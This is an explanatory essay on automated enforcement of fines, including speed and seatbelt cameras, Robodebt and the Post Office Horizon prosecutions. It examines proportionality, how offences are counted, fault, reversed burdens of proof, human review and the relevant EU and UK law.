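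The Dutch Council of State, which had upheld all-or-nothing repayment of childcare benefit for years, adopted a stricter proportionality test in February 2022, in a case about a home that the mayor of Harderwijk had closed because of drugs. Dutch courts had previously overturned such decisions only if no reasonable official could have made them. They can now ask whether a measure is suitable, necessary and balanced, and they review it more strictly when its consequences are severe or affect fundamental rights. Dutch legislation already set a higher standard for administrative fines, requiring officials to match the fine to the seriousness of the breach and how far the person is to blame. If a regulation fixes the amount, officials must still reduce it for anyone who shows that special circumstances make it too high.

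American law is more tolerant of harsh fines. The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "excessive fines", which the Supreme Court interprets as fines grossly disproportional to the gravity of the offence. In *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019), the court confirmed that this limit binds the states as well as the federal government. Indiana had seized a $42,000 Land Rover from Tyson Timbs, a small-time heroin seller, although the maximum fine for his crime was $10,000. In 2020 a federal appeals court applied the limit to parking tickets in Los Angeles. It upheld a $63 fine for overstaying at a meter but told the lower court to consider whether a further $63 penalty for paying late was excessive. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a person's ability to pay matters.

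A judge who looks at one ticket at a time will probably approve most camera fines under any of these tests. The total of the fines can be much harder to justify, and it depends on how many offences the system counts.

### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

Before they wrote *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, the same four academics tested how programmers would turn a speed limit into code. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that they took speed data from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius and combined it with a file of the speed limits along the route. Computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, then had two weeks to write programs that would find violations and issue mock tickets.

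Fifty-two programmers worked separately. One group had to implement the letter of the law and another its intent. A third received a spoken briefing and a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.

The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability* reports that, for the same hour-long drive, some computer programs issued no tickets and others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit. Hartzog and colleagues later reported that the highest total was more than 500 tickets, on a route where a driver would pass two police cars at most. The programs all used the same speeds and limits, so a better sensor would not have reduced the difference.

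The programmers had to make choices that the law had left open. If a car takes a reading every second and stays above the limit for two minutes, that could count as 120 offences or one. It could count as two if the driver dips below the limit for a second halfway through. They also had to decide whether a long offence was worse than a short one, and whether to ignore small excesses. The car sometimes went over the limit on hills even with its cruise control set to the limit, so a program with no margin would have ticketed a driver who was trying to obey.

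Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that when the researchers asked the programmers whether they would drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one said no. The other said she would if she could build in a secret exemption for herself.

These were students without legal training, and no court would uphold 500 tickets for one commute, but experienced coders also disagree. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which three experienced coders separately translated the same provisions of Australia's Copyright Act into formal logic. They matched exactly on at most 10 per cent of the terms and on none of the rules. When terms with the same meaning counted as matches, agreement rose to about half of the terms but only 3 per cent of the rules. According to *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent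 Records* (2026), such coders diverge unless they first agree on key terms. For a speed camera, the key term is "an offence", and it seems wrong to let a contractor decide what it means.

### One mistake photographed four times

Suppose a council lowers the speed limit on a stretch of road. A driver who uses the road twice a week misses the new sign and keeps driving at the old speed. The first notice takes a fortnight to arrive, and by then a camera has photographed the car four times. Britain's standard penalty for speeding is £100 and three points, and this driver does not qualify for a speed awareness course.

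| Counting rule | Offences | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One for each photograph | 4 | £400 and 12 points |
| One for each week | 2 | £200 and 6 points |
| One until the first notice arrives | 1 | £100 and 3 points |

The choice of rule matters far more than the size of the fine. The driver would normally face a ban under the first rule but would hardly notice the penalty under the third.

One argument for counting each photograph is that the driver put pedestrians at risk on four separate days. But the driver's fault lay in missing one sign, and nothing in the following fortnight revealed the mistake. The last three penalties also arrived too late to slow the driver down on the journeys they punished. They are hard to defend as necessary, except perhaps to make other drivers look out for signs.

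A driver who passed a speed limit sign four times without noticing it would produce the same photographs as one who saw it and ignored it. Counting only one offence until the first notice arrives would spare the deliberate speeder three penalties. This allowance could be limited to one camera and to speeds within a few miles per hour of the first, so that somebody who noticed the flash could not spend the next fortnight driving much faster. After the notice, each new offence would count in full. A deliberate speeder could still benefit once, but that seems reasonable if it avoids banning people over a single missed sign.

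The law already limits the number of penalties in some cases. British courts normally impose only the highest single set of points for offences committed on the same occasion, though offences on four different days would not qualify. Hungary's toll rules allowed only one fine per vehicle for unauthorised road use in any eight-hour period. EU rules used to require lorry drivers to produce tachograph records for the current day and the previous 28 days. The Court of Justice's *Judgment in Joined Cases C-870/19 and C-871/19* (2021) held that a driver who could not do so faces one penalty, however many records are missing.

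Bulgarian tax officials penalised a beach bar separately for each of 85 sales it failed to record. At 500 leva per sale, the total was 42,500 leva, according to Law and Pluralism's *Beach and bar management EOOD v. National Revenue Agency (Bulgaria)*. Separate penalties make more sense if staff decided 85 times not to print a receipt than if the till broke and nobody noticed until closing time. In November 2025 a Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice whether a toll fine may depend only on the type of vehicle and the number of unauthorised journeys, according to EUR-Lex's *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Győri Törvényszék (Hungary)* (2026).

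### Penalties set for rare detection

Hartzog and colleagues argue that legislators wrote many laws on the assumption that enforcement would be expensive and therefore occasional. Automation removes the expense but usually leaves the penalties alone. They do not work through the figures, but economists have a standard way of doing so, which Gary Becker set out in 1968. The average penalty that a person can expect for each breach is:

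expected penalty = probability of detection × fine

If the police catch one speeding lapse in 50 and the fine is £100, each lapse costs a driver £2 on average. If new cameras catch nine in ten, the average rises to £90. The cameras have then made speeding 45 times more expensive, though nobody has voted for the increase. To keep the average at £2, the fine would have to fall to about £2.22.

Van Doren, in *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, suggests that strict laws with limited enforcement might be "optimal hypocrisy", because the strict rule satisfies activists and weak enforcement keeps everyone else from complaining. His example is a motorway in suburban Maryland with a limit of 55 mph, where anyone who drove that slowly would risk being hit from behind.

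A field experiment by Browne, Gazze, Greenstone and Rostapshova in Fresno, California, shows what can happen when weak enforcement becomes strict. The city restricted when households could water their gardens, but inspectors rarely caught anyone. When the city used smart meters to detect breaches automatically, the share of households it punished rose from 0.1 to 14 per cent. Violations fell by 17 per cent and water use by 3 per cent, but complaints rose more than tenfold and the city cancelled the programme. The size of the fines had little effect on water use.

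One objection to this arithmetic is that the expected penalty of £2 per lapse may have been too low all along. If the average lapse does £10 of harm to other people, £90 is still too much, and a fine of about £11 would match the harm at a detection rate of nine in ten. Nobody knows the true figure for a given road, and it must vary greatly with speed and the number of pedestrians, but a legislature that installs cameras should at least ask what the penalty is now meant to achieve.

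Drivers also adapt. *Data Enforced* (2021) examined speed cameras at 29 sites in Washington, DC. Citations fell by a third, from 1.18 per cent of passing traffic in the first month to 0.79 per cent after a year. At three other sites with unusually many citations, the rate fell as low as 0.5 per cent after three years. Some drivers may only have learned where to brake. Even if the whole drop reflected better driving, drivers who lapsed a third less often but faced 45 times the expected cost per lapse would still pay 30 times as much in total.

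A very small fine might cost more to collect than it raises, and people may treat it as a price. In an experiment at Israeli nurseries, parents collected their children late more often after the nurseries introduced a small fine for lateness. Penalty points could still deter drivers who are willing to pay £11, but drivers would also accumulate more points once detection becomes nearly certain.

Hartzog and colleagues would keep some slow human judgement in the process, though they acknowledge that it costs money and that police discretion can let in racial bias. Inefficiency is also a crude way to reduce penalties, because it lets some drivers off completely and charges others the full amount for the same lapse, whereas cutting the fine would treat them alike. Human review is worth having for other reasons, but it should not be a substitute for lowering fines that have become too high.

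Governments may be reluctant to cut fines that they have come to rely on. *Caution* (2024), a report by the Fines and Fees Justice Center, an American campaign group, says that Washington's mayor proposed 342 new cameras in 2023 and planned to use the projected $578 million to balance the city's budget.

### Grading the penalty by fault

The arithmetic assumes that every breach is a choice, but many of the lapses that cameras catch are accidental. The Fines and Fees Justice Center points out that a threat cannot deter people who do not know they are breaking a rule, and says that tickets do little to change how people drive later. The group opposes relying on fines, so its reading of the evidence should be treated with some caution. It is too pessimistic, because tickets can make drivers more careful afterwards.

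Dušek and Traxler (2019), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, used speed camera records for more than a million cars in a suburb of Prague. Drivers were ticketed only above a set speed, and the fine roughly doubled above a second, higher speed. Drivers just below and just above each threshold should be similar, so a difference in their later driving probably comes from the ticket or the larger fine. In the published version of the study, receiving a ticket reduced speeding by about a third, and the effect lasted at least two years. The larger fine had little additional effect.

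That result favours sending a warning before any fine. If drivers respond mainly to learning that a camera has caught them, a letter without a fine might achieve much of the same improvement. The Prague drivers all had to pay something, so the study did not test this. The weakness of warnings is that they allow deliberate offenders one breach without a fine, just as they do careless and unlucky ones. The state could withhold the warning from anyone driving too fast for it to be an accident.

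Tolerance margins protect drivers from penalties for measurement errors and small lapses of attention. When Chicago reduced its margin from 10 mph to 6 mph, its cameras issued more than 2 million tickets in the first year. But how far a driver exceeds the limit is only a rough guide to fault. Under a 10 mph margin, a driver who deliberately stays 9 mph over the limit avoids a ticket, while one who misses a sign and goes 11 mph over gets one. Once drivers know the margin, many will treat it as the real limit.

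California's speed camera pilot starts with a period of warnings, ignores speeds up to 10 mph over the limit and charges $50 for the smallest offence it penalises. The California DMV's *Speed Safety System Pilot Program* (2023) explains that the registered owner receives a civil penalty but no points, and cannot lose their licence over it. These limits suit a system that identifies the car but does not record the driver's state of mind.

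**Income-based fines** deal with a different unfairness. In Finland, a court or police officer sets a number of "day fines" according to the seriousness of the offence, and the value of each depends on the offender's income. The basic formula is:

one day fine = (monthly net income − €255) ÷ 60

In Finland, for an offence punished with 12 day fines, a driver with an income of €1,455 a month pays 12 × €20, or €240, while one with €6,255 a month pays 12 × €100, or €1,200. In 2023 a Finnish businessman, Anders Wiklöf, received a speeding fine of €121,000 under this system. Finland uses fixed amounts for minor speeding, so officials don't have to check a person's income when they exceed the limit by a few kilometres per hour.

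The day-fine formula makes a fine hurt rich and poor drivers more equally, but it does not measure blame. Someone who misread a sign and someone who was racing would owe the same if they had the same income and number of day fines. The number of day fines can reflect fault only if somebody has considered fault. Automated systems could take incomes from tax records, but under owner liability they might base the fine on a parent's income when a teenager was driving. In *Urbán*, the Court of Justice compared the fine with average pay in Hungary, not with what Urbán earned.

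The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 comes closest to requiring automated enforcement to take intent into account. Article 23 requires online platforms, apart from most small ones, to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, after a warning and for a reasonable period. It also covers people who frequently submit baseless complaints. Before suspending anyone, the platform must assess the individual case, including the number of offending items, their share of everything the person posted, their seriousness and, "where it is possible to identify it", the person's intention.

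The qualification about intention is realistic because most people post without explaining themselves, although a user who writes "let's see how long this stays up" has revealed a good deal about their intention. A platform that cannot tell what a user intended should rely on the other factors rather than guess. Its duty is also limited to these suspensions, so Article 23 does not govern how a platform treats a user who has broken only its own rules.

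Considering what share of a user's posts are illegal helps a platform set a proportionate penalty even when it doesn't know the user's intent. Suppose two users each post ten illegal items, one among 12 posts and the other among 5,000. A platform that counted only illegal items would treat the users alike, although such items made up 83 per cent of the first user's posts and 0.2 per cent of the second's. The second user is much more likely to have been careless, or to run a busy page that other people contribute to.

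A speed camera could make the same comparison, because it measures every car that passes. Five violations in 5,000 passes suggest ordinary inattention, while five in ten suggest that the driver ignores the limit. But to calculate the share of violations, the state would have to keep a record of every lawful pass, which is a lot of surveillance for a fairer fine. It could instead let drivers who contest a ticket submit their own car's log, so only those who wanted the comparison would have to reveal where they had been.

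## Proof, human review and appeal

A driver's log of lawful trips helps only if someone with the power to reduce the fine reads it. Cameras and matching programs rarely detect an excuse, so a reviewer, tribunal or court usually has to consider it. By then the accused may have to prove things that the state would normally have to disprove.

### The padlocked trunk

A reversed burden is a rule that makes the accused disprove guilt or some element of it. The leading European case is the European Court of Human Rights' *Salabiaku v. France* (1988). In July 1979 Amosi Salabiaku went to Roissy airport, near Paris, to collect a parcel of food from a relative. He couldn't find it, and an airline official showed him an unclaimed, padlocked trunk with no name on it. The official suggested that he leave it alone because it might contain prohibited goods. Salabiaku took it through the customs channel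 for people with nothing to declare, and officers found 10 kg of cannabis under a false bottom. Two days later a parcel of food with his name on it turned up in Brussels.

A French appeal court acquitted a man of importing drugs found in a trunk because he might have believed that the trunk was his. The same court upheld his conviction and 100,000-franc fine for smuggling, a customs offence. Customs law presumed that anyone in possession of smuggled goods was liable. To avoid liability, he had to prove, roughly, that he could not possibly have known what was in the trunk, and he could not prove this because he could have looked inside.

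The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found no breach of the presumption of innocence. It said that states may in principle punish "a simple or objective fact as such", whether or not it results from intent or negligence, which covers most of what cameras detect. The court also set limits, which it later applied in Mr Falk's case on the liability of car owners. A presumption of guilt must be reasonable given what is at stake, and must leave the accused a defence. France had stayed within these limits, partly because its judges had weighed the evidence and taken care not to apply the presumption automatically.

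The last point matters a good deal for automated enforcement because a program that penalizes every match applies its presumption automatically. Falk could at least take his fine to a judge, but such a right protects only people who can afford to use it.

Some reversed burdens are also heavier than others. Suppose a magistrate thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a driver checked a passenger's belt and believed it was still in place. The driver loses if he or she has to prove this on the balance of probabilities, but wins if he or she only has to raise the point with some evidence and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

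### Presuming that the machine worked

Some laws also presume that the device was working. According to Brown and Raj, Queensland and Victoria are the only Australian states or territories with such a rule for their cameras.

The presumption is easier to defend for speed than for seatbelts. Queensland's speed cameras are typically accurate to within 1 km/h at speeds up to 100 km/h. Technicians test them against vehicles travelling at known speeds, and every camera has a calibration certificate. The law requires no similar evidence for seatbelt detection. A seatbelt camera counts as working correctly if it takes the three required images, which it nearly always does, but no rule sets how clear they must be. A driver whose passenger is obscured by glare may therefore be unable to dispute that the camera worked, even though the disagreement is over what the image shows.

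England has a much broader presumption that covers computers in general. Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer-produced document in court had to show that the computer had been operating properly. In 1997, the Law Commission recommended repealing that requirement. Courts now presume that a computer was working unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that once a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the other side has to prove that it was not.

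The Post Office scandal showed how hard that first step can be. When Horizon, the accounting system in post office branches, showed that money was missing, the Post Office often prosecuted the subpostmasters who ran the branches. More than 900 were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, was pregnant when she went to prison in 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. The Court of Appeal cleared her in 2021, and in May 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of other convictions by statute.

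According to the barrister Paul Marshall's account in Computer Weekly, the presumption left defendants to explain Horizon's faults to a jury when they could only point to the shortfalls. The records that might have revealed a fault belonged to the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu. A burden of proof is usually reversed because the accused knows the facts best, but here the Post Office and Fujitsu were better placed to know them.

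Horizon could show only that the figures did not match. Theft and false accounting require dishonesty, which prosecutors inferred from the shortfall and from subpostmasters' attempts to make the books balance. Reliable software would have prevented most of these cases, but it still would not have distinguished a thief from someone who had given a customer too much change.

The British government asked for views on the presumption in early 2025. The reform it was considering would cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or a fraud detector's output. It would exclude photographs (including those from speed cameras), video and breathalyser readouts, on the reasoning that a device only captures or records them. A program's conclusion that a seat belt is under someone's arm looks more like generated evidence, but a prosecutor could avoid relying on it by showing the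 court only the photograph and a human reviewer's opinion of it.

In a submission, researchers who study AI in criminal justice proposed three levels of scrutiny for software evidence and wanted the burden moved to the prosecution (PROBabLE Futures, 2025). Their proposal would probably suit a fraud model better than a speed camera, since courts handle huge numbers of driving cases and could not hear an engineer in each.

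Parliament considered this question in 2026. *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing by the law reform charity JUSTICE, supported an amendment that would have set conditions for admitting computer evidence. By the time the House of Lords debated a revised version on 10 March, ministers preferred to use the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run their cases. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) quotes one peer's complaint that this would leave in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable". Another peer, Baroness Kidron, asked how a person could prove a glitch without proper access to the system that produced it.

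New rules could help with that even if the presumption stays, for example by requiring prosecutors to disclose a system's known faults before the defendant enters a plea. But they would not help the great majority of people fined by camera, who never go to court.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government reversed the burden of proof for welfare debts without changing the law. Its welfare department compared the earnings people had declared each fortnight with the yearly income on their tax records. If the figures differed, it asked the person to explain the difference online, often with payslips from several years earlier. If the person did not reply or had lost the payslips, a program spread the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt, much as MiDAS did with quarterly wages.

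Before Robodebt, staff did more of the checking themselves, including asking employers for records. Robodebt saved money largely by giving that job to recipients. The department could truthfully say that anyone with the right documents could correct the figure, but a casual worker whose old employer had closed might never find those documents.

Under social security law, the department needed evidence that a debt existed, and an average is not evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, set aside several of these debts in 2017 for that reason, and the department did not appeal. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so few other recipients heard about them and the scheme continued. The Dutch Council of State's settled cases had the same weakness.

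The department stopped calculating debts by averaging only after a case was brought in the Federal Court. The department had claimed more than A$2,700 from Deanna Amato, a local government employee in Melbourne, and had taken her tax refund of about A$1,700. When officials obtained her actual earnings, they found she had been overpaid by A$1.48. In November 2019 the government conceded that the debt it had calculated by averaging was not valid.

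In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy found, when he approved a settlement for the victims, that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Although all of them could have asked for a review, the government had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

Robodebt treated silence in a way that resembles Michigan's fraud findings, though it did not generally accuse people of lying. When a person did not answer, the department learned nothing new about their wages, but the program calculated a debt as though the person had confirmed the program's average of those wages.

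### What a reviewer is allowed to decide

Governments often answer criticism of automated penalties by pointing out that a person checks every case. That person may have one of two different jobs. An image reviewer checks whether the photograph shows a breach, such as a strap under the passenger's arm. A reviewer who may consider fault can also ask whether the driver knew, whether the passenger had an exemption or whether an emergency explains the speed, and can cancel the penalty if the answer is good enough. In the case of Lisa, the Perth mother whose daughter moved her own belt, an image reviewer working perfectly would still confirm the breach.

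People who review image matches catch some of the software's errors but can miss many others. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six Metropolitan Police trials of live facial recognition and published their findings in 2019. The software produced 42 matches, and officers rejected 16 of them as not credible. They managed to stop 22 of the remaining 26 people, and 14 of the 22 were the wrong person. The sample was small, and the software has improved since.

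Some officials with wider powers rarely use them. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the category but, according to the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon, did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily, may be one reason, but a clerk with a long queue and a duty to justify every change has other reasons to leave the result alone.

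The rate at which reviewers overrule a system is hard to interpret by itself. A rate below 1 per cent could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is really checking. Airports test whether screeners are paying attention by occasionally inserting a picture of a fictitious weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag. A camera agency could test its reviewers in the same way by mixing in photographs of passengers it knows were wearing their seat belts correctly. It could test fault reviewers with invented letters, some of which describe a valid exemption.

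People in Queensland can ask online for an official to review a fine, but Brown and Raj point out that only speeding notices mention this. If the official says that the notice was issued correctly, the driver still has to pay or go to court.

### Western Australia's withdrawn fines

Western Australia has published more about its reviews than most governments. Between 8 October 2025 and 17 April 2026, the state issued 53,890 seatbelt notices, according to WhichCar. Motorists challenged 3,381 of them, and the Department of Transport withdrew 2,043. A reader could get three very different percentages from these numbers:

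| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Challenges as a share of all notices | 6.3% |
| Withdrawals as a share of challenges | 60.4% |
| Withdrawals as a share of all notices | 3.8% |

The 60 per cent, which critics of the cameras prefer, covers only people who challenged their fines, and they were not a random selection of those who received one. They tended to be drivers who remembered the trip, had a certificate or had received many notices at once. Drivers who knew that their passenger had ignored a request to buckle up had little reason to challenge the fine. If the 60 per cent applied to every notice, the state would have had to withdraw about 32,500 of them, and nothing in the figures supports that.

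Bunch reports that the road safety minister, Reece Whitby, pointed to the lowest figure, the withdrawal of less than 4 per cent of fines, and said that the vast majority were accurate. That does not follow either, because it assumes that all 50,509 unchallenged notices were correct. Suppose that 10 per cent of those drivers also had grounds for a withdrawal but paid because they were busy or thought a challenge was hopeless. The share of all fines with grounds for withdrawal would then be about 13 per cent. If only 2 per cent of those drivers had grounds, it would be a little under 6 per cent.

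A withdrawal also doesn't always mean the photograph was wrong. Whitby said the state waived some fines because drivers had received several on the same day. The premier, Roger Cook, gave the same explanation in Net FM's *Millions of dollars in AI camera fines wiped*, saying people were often penalised two or three times before they knew about the first fine. One father, Shaw, had all his notices withdrawn except the first, which he planned to contest in court. In his case, the department objected to the number of penalties but still maintained that a breach had occurred.

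The 60 per cent figure may mix counts of fines and motorists. Bunch describes the 3,381 as fines, while 4X4 Australia, a motoring magazine, describes them as motorists, some of whom must have had several notices. Net FM instead reports 2,800 successful drivers and A$2.2 million in cancelled fines. At A$550 each, that would be 4,000 notices, or 1.4 per driver.

According to WhichCar, the state had issued more than 81,000 notices by September and overturned about 5,700. That is 7 per cent, nearly double the share in April. The share probably rose because publicity encouraged people to complain, the department worked through a backlog, and police prosecutors began dropping cases in which drivers had a reasonable defence. Each of these would increase withdrawals even if the cameras were no less accurate.

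A random audit would give a much better answer. The state could draw 1,000 notices from the full list, including those drivers had already paid, and have people who played no part in issuing them investigate each one. They would contact the driver, ask what happened and check for an exemption. If 50 of the 1,000 notices were unjustified, the rate for all notices would very likely be between about 3.5 and 6.5 per cent. The 1,000 investigations would be less than a third of the number of challenges the department had already handled by April.

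The auditors should record their reasons separately. If the belt was on correctly, the error was in detection. If a medical certificate was overlooked, the error was in record keeping. A driver who could not have known that a child had moved the strap has an excuse. Each needs a different remedy, but the state's published totals combine them. Some drivers would not reply, and the auditors should report those cases as unknown, whatever they suspect. The Dutch sample, in which 94 per cent of fraud labels were found to be unjustified, shows how much such a check can reveal without waiting for complaints.

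The government has shown little interest in this. When Freeman, the opposition's road safety spokeswoman, asked how many fines had been withdrawn after court challenges and why, the minister said the question was too complex to answer.

### What it costs to contest a fine

In Queensland, a driver who wants a court to decide has to attend once to enter a plea and again, probably months later, for the hearing. The court may be hundreds of kilometres away. The driver may have to pay for travel, childcare and perhaps a hotel, and lose two days' wages.

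The larger risk comes from the presumption that the camera worked. A driver who disputes the camera or its image has to say so on a form, and prosecutors can then bring engineers from the supplier, Acusensus, to testify. Brown and Raj cite the writer Gary Moorhead's estimate that flying them up from Melbourne costs A$8,000 to A$12,000, which the driver may have to pay if the prosecution wins. It is unclear how often courts order this, but a warning that it could happen may be enough to deter drivers from disputing the camera.

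Suppose a driver faces the standard fine of A$1,251 and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of winning. If losing costs only the fine, going to court costs A$250 on average (20 per cent of A$1,251), so it is worth contesting. If losing also means paying A$10,000 for the engineers, the average cost rises to about A$2,250, and it is cheaper to pay the fine. More generally, contesting makes financial sense only if:

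(1 − p) × (fine + expert costs) + own costs < fine

where p is the chance of winning. With A$10,000 in expert costs and none of the driver's own, p has to be above 89 per cent. With A$500 in travel and lost wages, it has to be above 93 per cent. A criminal court is supposed to acquit anyone whose guilt is in reasonable doubt, yet a driver with a good deal of doubt on their side would be sensible to pay.

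The calculation leaves out demerit points, which give some people a strong reason to contest a fine. A courier about to lose a licence may risk the A$10,000, but a pensioner with no savings cannot, however strong the case. People who live far from a court, care for someone at home, read little English or are too ill to deal with letters are also less likely to contest a fine, and may find even the free stages too difficult. Western Australia's reviews are free but could take up to 20 business days.

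Drivers who plead guilty may still get a smaller fine if they have a clean record and a sympathetic magistrate. Brown and Raj object that a lower fine is no substitute for an acquittal. They also suggest that the high proportion of guilty results lets the transport department keep praising the cameras' accuracy. A driver's decision to pay is very weak evidence of that accuracy if paying was the cheaper choice.

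The Post Office cases involved the same pressure with far more at stake. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, pleaded guilty to false accounting in 2008 after prosecutors agreed to drop a charge of theft. She had not stolen anything, but she was afraid of prison. Anyone counting convictions at the time would have taken hers as evidence that Horizon worked.

Payment can also end a case when the state has made the mistake. In the Australian Capital Territory, officials discovered in 2026 that a legal document authorising the cameras covered phones but not seatbelts, which cast doubt on around 13,000 fines. About 6,500 drivers had already paid. WhichCar quotes the head of the responsible agency as saying that once a person has paid, "that matter is settled", and their demerit points stand. He maintained that the photographs were correct and that the only problem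 was whether a court could admit them. That may be right, but only drivers who had not yet paid could still ask for a withdrawal.

Prosecutors need some protection from frivolous challenges, since drivers could make enforcement impossible by demanding an engineer for every ticket. Queensland could limit the costs a losing driver pays to the amount of the fine. It could also publish tested error rates for its cameras in daylight, at night and in glare, and let an engineer answer questions by video. Published error rates would help both sides, because drivers could see that they had a weak case before spending anything.

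### European rules on human involvement

The EU has two main laws that require a human role in automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

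In December 2023, the Court of Justice made it harder for an agency to escape the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having a clerk approve whatever the program suggested. The case involved a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

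The same reasoning should apply to a welfare agency whose staff nearly always follow a fraud score. The agency would then need either a law that permits this and provides safeguards, or staff who really decide for themselves. The Dutch program that refused debt settlements without any employee reading the file would be an even clearer case. Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU but relaxed this part in 2025, so most solely automated decisions are now lawful there if the organisation provides safeguards.

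A separate EU directive, rather than Article 22, applies when police or prosecutors process data to deal with criminal offences. The directive also restricts solely automated decisions, but lets national law authorise them if people can at least obtain human intervention. Which of the two covers a traffic fine depends partly on whether the offence counts as criminal and which authority imposes the fine.

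The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to design systems for high-risk uses so that people can effectively oversee them (Article 14). The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, disregard or reverse its output and stop it. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority (Article 26). These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices.

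The third annex covers systems that public authorities use to decide whether to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits, software used to detect cheating in exams, and several police uses. It does not plainly include cameras used to detect seatbelt violations. The Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written by people, so MiDAS's logic trees and the Dutch tax authority's fixed thresholds would probably fall outside it. Article 22 could still apply to them, because it concerns how a decision is made, regardless of how complex the software is.

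Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act requires anyone to consider intent. The GDPR lets some people state their point of view, and the AI Act gives overseers the authority to override the system's output. The law that creates the penalty determines whether an honest mistake is a reason to do so. If an EU country had Western Australia's seatbelt rule, a well-trained official could study the photograph of Lisa's daughter, read Lisa's letter and still have to confirm the fine because the strap was under the girl's arm.
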